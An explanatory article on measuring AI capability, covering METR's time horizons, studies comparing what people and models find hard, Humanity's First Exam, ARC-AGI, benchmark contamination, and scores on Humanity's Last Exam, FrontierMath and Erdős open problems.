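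Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that it applies to METR's curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with falling, constant or rising risk within tasks, however precisely METR measures it. The measured ratios are therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but not against a constant risk that differs from task to task.

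Tasks of the same length seem to differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at the same METR task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. Much of a model's success or failure must therefore depend on the particular task rather than on bad luck during an attempt.

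How this affects the 80% horizon is unclear. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds a tenfold overestimate, which it attributes to METR ignoring the differences between equally long tasks. But most of the alternative curves that METR tried in March 2026 gave recent models longer 80% horizons, in some cases twice as long.

Zhao also directly tested whether longer tasks are harder only because they give a model more chances to fail. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by one number and adds another, then repeats this with the next pair from two lists. A 48-step task begins with the same steps as a 24-step task, so if length only adds chances to fail, the model should do equally well on the first 24 steps of both. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model, got all of those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long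 one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

Most of Qwen's decline came from the longer lists in its instructions. When Zhao gave it the correct result after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. So in this experiment, making the task longer also made individual steps harder. Two fairly small models doing artificial arithmetic can't show how large the effect is in software work, but a time horizon clearly need not be how long a model can work before the accumulating risk of error makes it fail.

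### Why METR chose time

METR chose time partly because it differs from the usual measure of difficulty. In the AXRP interview, Rein, who also worked on GPQA, says that many benchmarks already rank models by how few people can answer the questions the models get right. Models could solve Olympiad problems but still struggled with errands such as booking a flight. METR times people who already have the necessary expertise, hoping to remove expertise from the measure and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein admits that this idea is hard to make precise and that METR has not systematically tried all the alternatives.

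Rein also argues that a success rate depends heavily on who attempts the task. In the made-up example above, 1 in 200 adults can solve the differential equation, but nearly all engineers might be able to. Filan objects that working time also depends heavily on who does the task, but the problem is smaller for time. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

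Measuring tasks by time also lets METR use one unit for tasks that take seconds and tasks that take days, so it can plot models from GPT-2 onwards on the same chart, which it couldn't do with a benchmark of uniformly hard questions.

### Recording several features of a task

The time a task takes does not capture all of its difficulty. METR found that models do worse on "messy" tasks, which are less clean and well specified, so the success rate on two-hour tasks depends on which ones METR chose. Messiness is hard to rate consistently, however. In the AXRP interview, Rein mentions a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because each comes with clear instructions and a scoring program.

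Evaluators could instead record several features of each task, such as working time, calendar time, what a client would pay, how clearly the goal is stated, and how much help a person had to give the AI. They could then check which features predict failure, and whether a benchmark contains too few tasks of some kind. A plausible feature may not predict failure, though. METR reports that the price of freelance programming jobs in the SWE-Lancer benchmark did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do them. A list of features is also much harder to interpret than a number of hours.

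Evaluators could also measure a task by the combined cost of the human and AI work it takes. If a programmer who earns $80 an hour finishes a task in five hours with $40 of AI use, the task costs $440. This measure suits how people now work, since few programmers want to do a long task without AI. It also covers teams and gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's. But the cost changes with the technology. If the same task takes two hours and $20 of AI use a year later, it costs $180. Evaluators would therefore need to compare tasks priced at the same date.

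### What each measure is better for

Time is better than difficulty for estimating how much work a model could take over, if the test resembles the job. An employer who needs a summary of a 500-page novel saves about two working days if a model can write it, even though half of all adults could write one too. Time also separates tasks that nearly every qualified person can do, which are hard to rank by difficulty because their success rates are all close to 100%.

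Rarity is a better measure than time for judging whether a model can provide expertise that its user lacks. If only one person in 100,000 can answer a two-minute question, a correct answer from a model saves the user far more than two minutes, because the user would otherwise have to find one of those people. For the same reason, rarity is more relevant to whether a model could help an amateur do something dangerous that normally requires a specialist.

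Ability scores estimated from the models' own results are enough to tell which of two models is stronger on a set of tasks, without measuring the tasks' time or difficulty. Comparing a model with people in both endurance and expertise requires separate numbers for time and difficulty, because a single number can hide the difference between them. For example, dividing time by the success rate would give 400 minutes both for a two-minute equation that one adult in 200 can solve and for a task that everyone can do in nearly seven hours.

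## Whether models fail on the questions people find hard

Ranking models by human difficulty, whether measured by success rates or working times, assumes that models mostly fail on the questions people find hard. Researchers can test this by ranking the same questions by difficulty for people and again by difficulty for models. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

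In an early study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), several of the researchers who later built ADeLe tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting text. The models failed more often on questions that people found harder. But even the largest models made some mistakes on even the easiest questions, so users couldn't rely on a model just because a question was easy. The models tested are now several generations old.

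### Exams that students have taken

Exam boards have some of the best data on human difficulty, because they try out questions on large numbers of students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such data with the answers of 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. For the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students had tried each question. For the SAT, a US college admission test, the data were only labels of easy, medium or hard. The researchers estimated how hard the questions were for the models with the one-parameter formula from item response theory.

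| Exam | Questions | Correlation of human and machine difficulty | All questions: share that about 90% of models solve | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

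The correlations are low, but almost all of the mismatch comes from models solving many questions that people find hard. Models rarely fail questions that people find easy. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, the share that more than half of the models got wrong was at most 1.3% in every exam.

The last two columns are more informative than the correlations. In mathematics, nearly all the models solve 55% of all questions but only 32% of the hardest third, so questions that are hard for students are also somewhat harder for models. In medicine, the hardest third is almost as easy for models as the whole exam. A medical student who has forgotten a rare drug interaction will miss a question that a model can answer from any of the many texts it was trained on.

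The correlation for medicine, 0.13, is low also because the models made few errors. On three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models were right, so these questions differ by at most two correct answers. One lucky guess by a weak model can therefore move a question past hundreds of others in the ranking. Even an accurate measure of human difficulty could not correlate well with such a ranking.

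In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) partly avoided this problem by recording how much probability a model gives to the right option. A model that gives it 95% and one that gives it 55% would both choose it, but the first is more certain. They tested 18 open-weight models on 549 questions from US school tests in reading, history and economics, and on 504 from Cambridge reading exams. Each model answered every question four times, with the options reordered so that each appeared once in every position.

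Säuberli and colleagues then compared the models' average probability of the right answer with the share of students who chose it. The correlation was highest for the lowest of four levels of the Cambridge exams, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On the school tests it was mostly weaker and varied a lot from grade to grade. Larger models were not clearly closer to the students than smaller ones. The researchers calculated each correlation from only 42 to 262 questions, so random error is large. Those questions were all written for one grade or level, so they differ less in difficulty than questions from a whole school system would. The researchers conclude that test designers should not use these models in place of students to try out new questions.

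### Models' guesses about what people find hard

Models' estimates of how hard people find questions are not much more accurate than machine difficulty. Li, Chen and colleagues gave each model the exam questions with their correct answers and asked it to estimate how hard they were. The estimates' correlation with the students' results averaged 0.28, the same as the average for machine difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the stronger GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The advanced models tended to rate questions as easier than students found them, and their ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

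Averaging GPT-5's estimates from several prompts, including ones that described weak, average and strong students, raised its correlation to 0.47. The researchers attribute the rise to averaging out noise, since the models were poor at imitating students. Telling a model to answer the exam as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The difficulty estimates also barely predicted the models' own mistakes. When a model got one question right and another wrong, it had rated the one it missed as harder 56% of the time on average, and 67% of the time for GPT-5. The models had the correct answer in front of them and were estimating how hard a question would be on an exam, so Li, Chen and colleagues go too far when they interpret this result as a lack of self-knowledge. A model might still predict its own errors well if asked to.

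Poor guesses are a problem for any scale that relies on models to judge human difficulty, including ADeLe, although its detailed rubric should help.

### Mathematics problems and thousands of models

The match is also weak on harder mathematics. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult problems rated on a scale used for mathematics contests. The rank correlation between the ratings and difficulty for the models was 0.34. Kendall's coefficient for the same data was 0.25, which implies that when two questions have different ratings, the higher-rated one is also harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

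Averaging over all questions with the same rating should remove much of the noise, but the correlation between the rating and the models' average accuracy was still only −0.52. So accuracy didn't fall steadily from one rating to the next, though some ratings may have few questions.

It is doubtful whether the ratings measure human difficulty. They are meant to reflect how much reasoning a person needs, but nobody timed or tested students on the 2,000 questions, and researchers often have language models assign such ratings. If a model assigned these, 0.34 would measure how well models' errors match a model's guess at how much reasoning people need.

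Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, had far more models, between 4,354 and 5,870 on each of six benchmarks. They took the answers from a public leaderboard of open models, estimated machine difficulty, and compared it with features that people often take as signs of difficulty. Most of the correlations were weak, and the same feature could point in opposite directions:

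| Feature | Benchmark | Correlation with machine difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | MATH (contest problems) | 0.56 |
| Length of answer | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | −0.28 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |

A question's school grade also hardly predicted how difficult it was for models. The correlations were all positive only on one set of school science questions, and even those were weak.

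This study is weak evidence that models and people struggle with different things, because it has no human success rates. Its estimates of machine difficulty are very precise, since they come from thousands of models, but it compares them with features such as answer length and school grade. Answer length can be a misleading measure of human difficulty, because a short answer can require a long calculation and a long one can be obvious. Kordi and colleagues also found that the features do not consistently correlate with one another, so they can't all be good measures of human difficulty. The study does give a good reason not to use answer length or school grade to order questions for models.

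### Whether better measures of difficulty agree

People who want to rank models by human difficulty can reply that models and people do fail on the same questions, but that poor measures make the overlap look smaller than it is. Random error in a measure lowers its correlation with other measures. For example, if half of the variance in the DeepMath ratings were random error, a correlation of 0.34 would rise to 0.34/√0.5, or about 0.48, with error-free ratings.

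The range of questions matters even more. On METR's tasks, which take people from seconds to many hours, human working time explains 81% of the variation in machine difficulty, a correlation of 0.9. If the tasks had only a quarter of the original spread in difficulty, the correlation would fall to 0.46, assuming the same straight-line relationship and the same scatter around the line. DeepMath's problems are all fairly hard, and each set of school questions is for one grade, so some of the low correlations could come from a relationship as strong as METR's.

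Even a good measure of what people find hard may not match what models find hard. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) studied problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates. The difficulty scores correlated strongly with contestants' performance but aligned poorly with measurements taken from the models' solutions. Some of those measurements, such as output length, are only indirect signs of difficulty for a model, so this is not a clean test of whether models fail on the same problems. The medical exam is another example, since hundreds of students attempted each question and the models still had no great trouble with the hardest third.

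The reply is therefore right about broad comparisons, since almost any model will do better on a ten-second task than on a ten-hour one. Human results are much less informative about questions of roughly similar difficulty, which are the ones that separate the leading models.

### Humanity's First Exam

Exam questions rarely reveal models failing at something easy, so Google DeepMind looked for such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 prompts. The test's name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. In one prompt, which shows several coffee mugs, the model must count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

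The researchers began with social media posts about embarrassing mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly.

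This filters questions against models, as Humanity's Last Exam does, but much less strictly. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the chance of at least one error in their 20 attempts would be 46%. Models may therefore nearly always get many of the questions that passed the filter right.

Each original question has three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout, making 136 families of four prompts. The model answers each prompt four times. Under "family pass^4", a family counts as solved only if all 16 answers are right. Under "family pass@4", succeeding at least once is enough. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model succeeds at least once but not every time.

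The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. The top five got 96–98% of prompts right on a single attempt and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. The weakest model got 18.6% on family pass^4.

A few errors lower family pass^4 a lot. Each model answered every prompt six times, and the usual estimate of pass^4 on a prompt is the share of all sets of four answers that contain no error. If a model got five of the six answers right, that share is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The same answers give a pass@4 of 100%, so a single wrong answer creates a gap of 67 points on that prompt.

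Astra makes most of its mistakes on a few families of questions. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers would be 0.978^16, or 70%. The actual figure is 92.4%, so the model must be fully reliable on most families. Similarly, in METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task mostly either all succeed or all fail. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that an error rate of 2–4% can make most multi-step tasks fail if the errors compound. Like Ord's half-life hypothesis, this assumes that every step carries the same risk. But Astra would usually complete a task made only of steps it handles reliably, and could fail far sooner on one that depends on a step from its weak families.

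The results are not evidence that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. If a rater's errors were independent, a rater with that accuracy would get a perfect result on only 21% of families. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure should be higher, but it could easily be below Astra's 92.4%. People may also fail on such questions for different reasons than models do, such as carelessness that a second look would correct.

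### Weak perception

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam to errors in visual perception. Rojas breaks these errors down further, with misjudged positions, directions or paths accounting for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols, presumably because this can't recover a detail that the model misread.

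Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%. If these prompts account for 73% of errors, their error rate is at least about twice that of the others. Part of the difference may come from the researchers' decision to keep questions that models had failed.

Most of the exam studies used no images, which helps explain why they found so few questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Li, Chen and colleagues removed SAT reading and writing questions that depended on a figure, and Säuberli and colleagues removed school questions that nobody could answer without seeing the full image. Counting the mugs in a picture takes a person a few seconds and no education, but it relies on a visual system that took a very long time to evolve. A scale based on human success rates places such a question near the bottom, however complex the processing needed to answer it.

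### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old solutions should not help much.

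That first version no longer separates the best models from people. Based on Epoch AI's difficulty and slope values for it, a model at Claude Fable 5's level on the September 2026 index should solve about 97% of it, and newer models have since scored higher on the index.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* reports that more than 400 people took it and averaged 60%, a modest score for a test meant to be easy but far above the best models at that time. By February 2026, Google was reporting 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model.

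The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then changed the format with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal by acting. People could complete every game, while the leading models at the time scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a model that finishes a game but takes far more actions also gets a low score. The models tested in March are several generations behind the ones released in November, so their scores shouldn't be taken as current.

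The history of these tests suggests that questions people find easy but models get wrong may not stay hard for models. The gap between people and models on ARC-AGI-2 closed within about a year. Developers work on the failures that a well-known test exposes, and the test's designers then have to find new ones. Google DeepMind expects the same to happen with its own exam and, according to Rojas, is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

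### Leaked answers and changed wording

Models can also solve hard questions because a benchmark's questions and answers were in their training data, which is called contamination. A question being hard for people doesn't prevent this, since a model can memorise the answer to a research problem as easily as the answer to a sum.

Contamination raises scores most on the hardest questions. Suppose a model would normally solve 90% of the easy questions in a test and 20% of the hard ones, and that it has memorised the answers to a random fifth of each. Its score rises to 92% on the easy questions and to 36% on the hard ones. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 56, so human difficulty looks less closely related to machine difficulty than it is.

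Humanity's Last Exam has a private set to help detect overfitting to its public questions, and Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions doesn't work if the two sets differ in difficulty, or if a company keeps the private questions that pass through its servers during testing.

Another check is to reword the questions. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite mathematics problems so that other models would be more likely to get them wrong. One problem concerns a table tennis tournament with twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, in which the left-handers won 40% more games. The rewritten version uses the letters R and L for the numbers of players, but the answer is still 36 games. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved the original problem but not the rewritten one.

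They also collected rewritten problems that required the same reasoning as the originals. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on the easiest group, from 69% to 56% on the middle group and from 63% to 44% on the hardest. Memorisation and a general sensitivity to wording may each explain some of this drop. The researchers assume that people would find both versions equally hard, but they did not test this on anyone. The rewriting model had also learned to find wordings that cause models to make mistakes, so an ordinary paraphrase would probably lower accuracy less.

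Stronger models were less sensitive to rewriting. GPT-5 solved 28 of 30 contest problems in their original form and 26 in rewritten versions, some of which required extra reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 27 both times. Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model, fell from nine to one.

### Ranking models

How much these mismatches matter depends on whether someone uses human difficulty to rank models, to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, or to infer that a model is competent in general.

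Ranking models requires the least agreement between human and machine difficulty. Over hundreds of questions, those that models find unexpectedly easy or hard largely cancel out, so the correlation can be fairly low as long as success rates fall overall as questions get harder for people.

A weak relationship still makes the ranking less precise. If a model's success rate falls by 15 percentage points from one level to the next, a 3-point measurement error moves its halfway level by a fifth of a level. If the rate falls by only 3 points per level, the same error moves it by a whole level. Two models half a level apart would be easy to separate in the first case and nearly impossible in the second.

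The ranking of models also depends on whether a test uses easy or hard questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the combined indexes of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which consist mainly of hard tasks. On Humanity's First Exam, which uses easy questions, Faisal reports that it gets all 16 answers right in 73.7% of families, nearly 19 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, also scores higher, at 80.5%. A company that wants to automate thousands of simple visual checks would do better to choose a model by its results on Humanity's First Exam.

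### Predicting success on one question

How hard people find a question is a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. At a correlation of 0.34, one ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. On the medical exam, where the correlation is 0.13, it accounts for under 2%, so knowing that most medical students got a question wrong barely helps predict whether a current model will get it right.

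Other models' results are much more useful. Kordi and colleagues sorted questions into ten bands by how hard a pool of models found them, then tested Qwen3 models that weren't in the pool. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest band to the hardest, so difficulty for one group of models carries over to new models, at least fairly similar ones. ADeLe's ratings also help to predict individual results when combined with a model's own record.

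Someone who depends on a particular answer can test the model on several versions of the question, as Google DeepMind does, because a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A model with an 80% chance of answering correctly will probably pass one trial, but its chance of passing 16 independent trials is under 3%.

### Inferring general competence

The most ambitious use of human difficulty is to conclude that a model has an expert's general competence because it passes an expert's exam. The same inference is often reasonable for people. A medical student who answers the hardest licensing questions has usually also learned the easier material, spent time with patients and acquired ordinary skills such as counting the pills in a bottle, even though the exam doesn't test all of this.

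An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that this link does not hold for AI. Developers optimise models for leaderboards. According to the article, this only makes the models better at the specific test, whereas studying for a test builds understanding in people. Scale Labs, a site of the company that helped build Humanity's Last Exam, says that a high score on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but not by itself the ability to do independent research.

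Some experimental evidence casts doubt on whether skills spread across levels of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues trained seven small and medium-sized models on questions from one difficulty band at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance, and some models did worse on distant bands than they had before the training. Training on hard questions did not reliably improve performance on easy ones, or vice versa. However, the bands reflect how hard the questions are for models rather than for people, and a short round of extra training is very different from building a leading model, which learns from material at every level.

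When models improve on one test, at least some of that improvement carries over to others. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each model a single capability value, and it explained 86% of the variation in benchmark scores. It could not have done so if each improvement stayed within one test. A high score on a hard exam is good evidence that a model will also do well on other benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about work that doesn't resemble a benchmark. None of the models tested on Hong's office tasks met the standard for an employee, although most people who meet that standard would fail nearly every question on Humanity's Last Exam.

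## Testing models beyond the hardest questions people can answer

Ranking models by question difficulty requires questions that the best models still get wrong. By late 2026, even the hardest exams that people had written had few such questions left. Some evaluators now use problems that nobody has solved, while others generate puzzles and calculate how hard each one should be before anyone attempts it.

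### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, o1 scored 8.0%. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. OpenAI published the later scores in this table when it announced GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | – |
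| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 65.0% |

The tools included web search and running code. A model could find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs of copying, and answers confirmed as copied counted as wrong.

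The four Anthropic models score within 1.4 points of each other with tools. Sampling error on 2,500 questions is about one point, so these results show no clear progress between spring and September. The models did improve on a test of scientific computing tasks, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4%.

Wrong answer keys are a likely reason for the plateau. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, 65% would be close to the limit. Refusals are another likely reason. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent run while refusing to answer 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as failures, the model got 58% of the other questions right.

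Humanity's Last Exam could still separate some models in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 5 points higher on it. By November the company was using HLE-Diamond instead, on which Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% in October. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on that version. The exam is therefore not saturated in the way MMLU is, but the original version has little room left to measure further improvement.

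### Scores on FrontierMath

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Tier 4, lasted about a year:

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 2 |

The audit that corrected or removed over a third of the problems explains part of the jump between March and June, but not the later rise, because both models in that comparison were tested on version 2. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards scores. GPT-6 Astra's exact score of 97.6% therefore means it solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, leaving at most one that no model had solved.

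At about the same time, the best models came close to the maximum score on other tests. The six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that people could complete but the best models could not in March. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI changed two settings when it ran Astra, and says the changes do not target the test specifically.

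### Solved once and solved reliably

As with pass@k, a model given repeated attempts can solve many more problems at least once than it solves in any single run. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight in total. It must therefore have solved four of the eight in both runs and failed each of the other four once.

More attempts don't always help. Epoch AI took ten FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model 100 more times on each, for a total of 132 attempts per problem, but it still solved none. That suggests a success rate below about 2% on each problem, unless some of the answer keys were wrong. By March 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems across all of Epoch AI's runs. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% is equivalent to about 18 problems, only two fewer.

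GPT-6 Astra's 98% is much stronger evidence of reliability than a list of problems solved once, because it measures success in a single run through the test. If Astra had at most an even chance on a tenth of the problems, its expected score would be at most 95%. Some doubt remains because a model with an independent 90% chance on every problem would solve at least 40 of 41 in about 7% of runs, and because OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting. Astra can clearly solve most of Tier 4 most of the time, but the result doesn't show that it would solve each problem on every attempt.

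### FrontierMath Erdős

Open problems have no known solutions, so a benchmark of them can't be too easy when it is released, and models can't have memorised the answers. But grading is difficult because there is no answer key.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) solves this by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture.

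Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 problems from the 652 that were still open. He chose only problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person found them. He also avoided problems that obviously followed from one another, although seven concern the same kind of number set and one new idea might settle several of them.

The oldest dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, and the second has a slightly smaller largest number. Starting from 1 and doubling at each step gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could not be smaller than this by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily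 small fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can run code and consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but has no internet access. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and proves the original statement instead of an easier one.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, while two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Epoch also made many extra attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. In total, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

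| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these problems every time and the other three only sometimes. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

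The official score depends on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but the attempt cost $405 at the model's final prices, so it didn't count.

Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers scores. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore find the right argument but run out of money while translating it. Translation may be getting easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal language in 30 hours.

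By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI solved many of them that month, when it released over 700 proofs at once. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before August. The total of 17 combines the work of everyone who tried, with whatever budgets they had, so it is not the score of any one model.

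The 17 solved conjectures will become less useful as their proofs enter training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing them and comparing all models on the rest. That works for models released afterwards but is unfair to earlier ones. Astra's two official successes are among the 17, so it would score 0% on the other 51, which remain partly because it failed to solve them. The same problem affected the filter models on Humanity's Last Exam.

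### First Proof

The First Proof project uses research problems that their contributors have solved without publishing the solutions. Unlike with open problems, the contributors know that people can solve these and roughly how hard they are.

In June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten problems in the second round. Thirty experts graded the 39 submissions without knowing where they came from, with two or three reading each one. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system solved six or seven problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The totals are ranges because a proof with small, easily repaired flaws could pass, and some proofs were borderline.

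The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same OpenAI model at its core. When that model got stuck, it could call other models, including Claude and Gemini. The system's lead of about two problems therefore came from this setup rather than from a better underlying model.

In one case the system used a strategy that the problem's contributors had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. The amount of work involved is less of an obstacle for a model than for people.

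First Proof can credit a good argument that would be difficult to write in Lean, but experts must grade each new system's answers. Adamczewski and Bloom also think First Proof's problems may not be hard enough for current models. All four systems ran before GPT-6 Astra existed.

### How hard an unsolved problem is

A problem may be unsolved because it is hard or because few people have tried it. Suppose any mathematician who spends a month on a certain problem has a 2% chance of solving it. If three have tried, the chance that it is still unsolved is 94%. If 200 have tried, the chance is only 2%. So the fact that a problem is unsolved is strong evidence of difficulty only if many capable people have worked on it.

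Bloom has criticised the use of his database as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them better known. The solutions to these problems were simple variations on known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the one with the 18-page proof, and calls their solution a watershed.

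Some problems thought to be open have already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. Similarly, on FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have shortened its work on one problem by finding a 2011 paper unknown to the problem's author.

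An open problem may also be too easy to separate current models. Epoch AI has another benchmark of open problems, in which the model constructs an object and a program checks it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one of these problems, in the category "Moderately Interesting". Epoch ran three other models on the same problem, and all three solved it at least some of the time.

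Success rates on open problems are hard to compare for the same reason. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1–2% succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 3%, on 68 problems that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty. Many of the earlier attempts were probably on easier problems, so the small difference between the rates may understate the improvement.

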